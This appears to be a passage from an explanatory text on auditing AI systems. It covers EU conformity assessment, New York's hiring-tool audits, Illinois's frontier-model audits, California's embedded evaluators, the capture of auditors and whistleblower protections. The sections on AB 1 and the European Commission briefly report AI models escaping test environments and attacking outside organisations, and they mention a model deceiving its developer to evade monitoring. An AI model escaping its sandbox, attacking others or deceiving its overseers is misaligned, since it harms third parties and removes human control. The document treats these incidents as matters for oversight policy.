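Regular retests help, but small ones can take months to detect a change. Suppose a checker repeats the filter test with 300 attempts every month and raises an alarm at nine or more failures. If an update triples the failure rate from 1% to 3%, the test has about a 55% chance of detecting it in the first month and about a 90% chance within three months. An office that learns of updates from its supplier can run a larger test on the day of the change instead of waiting for the monthly test to detect it.

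### Reporting what nobody could test

Readers tend to take silence about a claim as approval, so the checker's report has to name the gaps. Casper and colleagues add that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A report on the welfare office might read:

> We drew 59 of last year's 2,000 "investigate" files at random. Each contained a review dated before the letter, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the files lack one. We could not tell from the logs whether caseworkers could reverse a recommendation before June. Caseworkers caught 24 of the 60 errors we placed among their files, which is compatible with the 50% the office claims. The supplier refused to show us its training data, so we could not test its claim that it removed postcodes before training. These findings apply to version 4.2 until the supplier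 changes it.

The supplier's refusal doesn't show that its claim is false, since the data may contain other people's private records. But the office can no longer say that an outsider has confirmed the removal of postcodes. It can still ask the checker to submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, which would show whether the postcode affects the recommendation, even without access to the training data.

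## Who does the checking, with what access and powers

A supplier can refuse to show its training data to a checker hired by the welfare office, because the checker has only the rights set out in the contract. A regulator could demand the data but might have no staff who know what to look for. The table compares the possible checkers, including embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing access inside a developer's organisation.

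| Checker | Independence | Access | Skill | Power over the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | None | Complete | Knows the system best | Can correct or withdraw the system |
| Notified body | The provider chooses and pays it | Documents, and the data or model if necessary | Strong on products, often newer to AI | Can refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Paid auditor | The client usually chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract or law provides | Varies widely | An unfavourable report |
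| Government institute | Needs the company's cooperation, not its money | Usually by agreement | High for general-purpose models | Usually none |
| Regulator | High | A legal right to documents and sometimes the model | Often short of specialists | Orders and fines |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on who makes the appointment | Continuing | High, if the pay attracts specialists | Depends on who receives the reports |
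| Journalist | High | Public records, leaks and voluntary cooperation | Varies | Publicity |
| Employee | Relies on the company for a living | Deep, but limited to the job | High | None beyond reporting the problem |

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute employ specialists who can test a model as skilfully as its developer can. But most of their testing depends on the developer's agreement, so a developer that dislikes the results can offer less access next time.

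### Providers and notified bodies

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including welfare and hiring, the provider does this alone, through a procedure called internal control. It checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

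When a provider checks its own system, its engineers know it better than any outside inspector would, and a false declaration can lead to a fine. But the people who design the tests also judge whether they are adequate. If they tested a welfare model mainly on salaried applicants because those records were easier to obtain, they would also decide whether that sample was good enough.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes face recognition. A notified body must assess these systems unless the provider has fully applied the EU's technical standards. A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a member state has authorised to assess products. Notified bodies also assess many products that contain AI, such as medical devices. According to the preamble to the EU's 2026 amendment, national arrangements for conformity assessment are late, so even providers that want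 an outside assessment may have to wait for one.

After the sale, national authorities can demand documentation and training data, and source code if other methods fail. Each member state decides how far its authority may fine public bodies, so in some countries the authority may be able to order the welfare office to stop using its model but have no power to fine it.

### New York City's hiring audits

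The best evidence on mandatory AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

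*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The students could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its process.

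An employer without a published audit may use no covered tool or may consider its tool exempt. It may also have withheld a bad result or posted the audit where nobody would look. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. Of the 391 employers, 18 published an audit. That is almost full compliance if 5% of the employers (about 20) used a covered tool, but less than 10% compliance if half of them did.

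Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Not publishing was probably cheaper for those employers, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more.

The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. The responsible department relied on complaints, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff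 found 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. If all 17 were real breaches, the department caught about 6% of them.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has committed to adopting most of them. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

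One remedy is to require every employer to state whether it uses such a tool and which exemption, if any, it claims. An employer could then hide a tool only by making a false statement. But a declaration can be worthless if nobody checks it. CalMatters' *State claims there’s zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025) describes a report in which 200 state agencies declared no automation of sensitive decisions, despite ample evidence of it. Journalists publicised the contradiction but had no power to order a correction.

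### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the final law does not. Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

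The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must then hire an auditor every year. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. It doesn't create a licence for auditors or an official list of them. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year.

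The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks, publication and truthful statements, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough or the model is safe, so a company that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" would be hard to fail.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require auditors to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The law doesn't expressly mention running tests on the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could reply that "materials" means documents.

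The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the methods and information used, disclose conflicts of interest, list everyone involved and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

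The developer redacts the report, and officials who ask for it may also receive a redacted version. A reader could therefore learn that the auditor found a deviation without learning what it was. This is a serious weakness because only the attorney general can seek penalties.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit thorough enough to reproduce a company's tests costs $1 million or more. The penalty for skipping a first audit might therefore be no more than the cost of the audit. Bad publicity and the higher penalty for repeat violations are stronger reasons to comply than the first penalty.

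### Embedded evaluators in California's AB 1

An auditor who visits each November may find that a developer's staff began using a dangerous model in March. An evaluator already working inside the company could have objected at the time. California's AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would have the state assign such evaluators to large frontier developers.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan makes the case for the bill in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). She argues that SB 53 left it unclear whether developers had to report any of the past year's incidents, so much of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure. Her main example is an attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

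The wording of SB 53, which Illinois copied almost exactly, supports her argument. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the attack caused no known injuries. It must also report catastrophic harm, for which the law sets a very high threshold. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count too, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

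AB 1 would explicitly cover incidents like that one and shorten the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risks before internal use as well as before release. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. The evaluators could then take their findings to an authority with the power to act on them.

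AB 1 would cover more companies than SB 53. It would lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, the figure the EU uses, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill. The bill would define large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

Daily contact can weaken an evaluator's independence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside large banks for years before the 2008 financial crisis. A review it commissioned from the finance professor David Beim in 2009 found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. An evaluator who works alongside developers every day, and may later want a job at their company, faces the same pressure. California could reduce this pressure by moving evaluators between companies every two or three years and barring them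 from working for those companies for a period afterwards. However, a new evaluator needs months to learn how a company works, and some specialists will refuse a job that limits their next one.

Congress may also prevent the scheme from starting. Newsweek describes a discussion draft of a federal bill that would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. As written, it could conflict with AB 1 and perhaps with Illinois's audits.

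### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

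The AI Office began by requesting information from companies. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

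The questions followed the attack on Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic, in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore not yet found a breach.

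Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission can reply that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

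The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that attacks outsiders harms them whether or not it is on sale. But the exemption is broad, and a court may hesitate to narrow it when a very large fine is possible. The Commission would have a stronger case if an escaped agent ran on a model already available to customers. If the Commission loses, the AI Office could still examine models on the EU market but might have little power over what a company does with a model before release.

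### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whose clients can replace it has a reason to please them. The risk of such capture is hard to measure in AI because nobody knows the true result to compare an auditor's report with, whereas inspectors can measure a factory's pollution independently. In a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan compared auditors' readings with independent measurements. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

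For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories also cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging a developer's internal controls. But the experiment is strong evidence that how auditors get their work affects what they report.

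Illinois could adopt a similar arrangement fairly easily. Its emergency management agency will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the law. The agency could collect the auditors' pay in the same way and assign an auditor to each company. It could also have a second auditor repeat parts of one audit in ten. An auditor who falsified 20 reports would have an 88% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.9²⁰).

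A California bill would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before conducting certain audits, according to an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. The public could report misconduct, and the state would keep those reports while the auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterwards. This would help customers avoid auditors with a bad record, but it wouldn't remove auditors' incentive to please their clients.

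SB 813, another Californian bill, would create a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to notes by the reading group AI Among Humans on a version of the bill, the commission would approve private verification organisations, and companies could choose whether to use them. Voluntary schemes tend to attract companies that expect to pass the checks. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), and an Assembly committee considered it in July 2026.

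The supply of auditors is a separate problem. New York's hiring audits already depend on a few firms. AI Audits USA cites a study in which Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about 20% of published reports and BABL AI about 16%. Frontier audits require rarer skills, but fewer companies need them. If Illinois's law covers ten developers and each audit takes six specialists four months, the state needs the equivalent of 20 full-time auditors. It is difficult to find 20 who understand frontier models and have not recently worked for a developer. Publicly funding training and competitive salaries would help more than loosening the definition of competence.

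### Employees who report problems

Employees may know about a problem long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

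These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside the safety team who finds a falsified test result does not qualify, and neither does a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegality to the authorities, but a company can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. AB 1 would strengthen the protections.

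A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such cases. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

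The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to decide between these accounts. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who sends out model weights or customers' data, but it could use a confidentiality rule to punish criticism. Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not help them, because it does not list outside evaluators as recipients. They would have a stronger claim if they had also reported a danger to a manager or the attorney general and could show that OpenAI dismissed them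 for doing so.

The dispute matters for audits whichever account is true. Auditors rely on interviews, and employees who have seen colleagues dismissed after contact with an evaluator will be wary of speaking freely. A developer could reduce that wariness by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation, on what staff may tell the evaluator without asking permission. Legislators could go further and protect employees who give truthful answers to any auditor the company must admit by law.

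### The case against mandatory audits

Opponents of mandatory audits can point out that nobody has settled how to do them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to access a hiring tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the law's data requirements, its metrics and the groups it counts. They work for an auditing company, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards yet exist for the safety of frontier models.

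Supporters can answer that auditors are unlikely to develop good standards without practice. Practice probably does help, but only if auditors publish their methods so that others can compare them. Illinois requires this, subject to redactions. It would also help if auditors started with narrow claims, such as whether a company ran a promised test. They can check these long before experts agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

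Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Smaller organisations need smaller audits. Suppose a checker needs ten days to sample the welfare office's files, run a seeded-error test and write a report. At €800 a day, the audit would cost €8,000, or 80 cents per application. A ten-person company with one hiring tool might still find that hard to justify. A legislature could exempt such a company or have the tool's supplier pay for one audit that all its customers can use, although a shared audit couldn't assess how well each customer's staff oversee the tool.

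Audits can also come too late. An opinion article published by CalMatters (2026) criticizes laws that rely on "audits that arrive long after the damage is done". If an auditor discovers in December that the welfare model wrongly flagged 12% of self-employed applicants, about 120 households have already waited for their money. This is a good reason to test a system before use and retest it after major changes, but annual audits are still worth keeping because they could spare later applicants the same delay.

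The most serious objection is that an audit can make a bad system look safe. When New York's law took effect, some news reports suggested that employers now had to prove their software was free of bias, although the law requires them only to calculate and publish ratios. An Illinois developer could similarly advertise that it had passed an independent audit, and customers might think the auditor had judged its model safe.

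Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring the first page of every report to name the claims the auditor did not test, and by banning advertisements that leave them out. They should also have regulators test the auditors. A regulator could arrange with a developer to plant ten faults in the developer's records, such as a missing test result or an approval dated after a release, and count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor found only two, the regulator would have good reason not to rely on that auditor's next favourable report.
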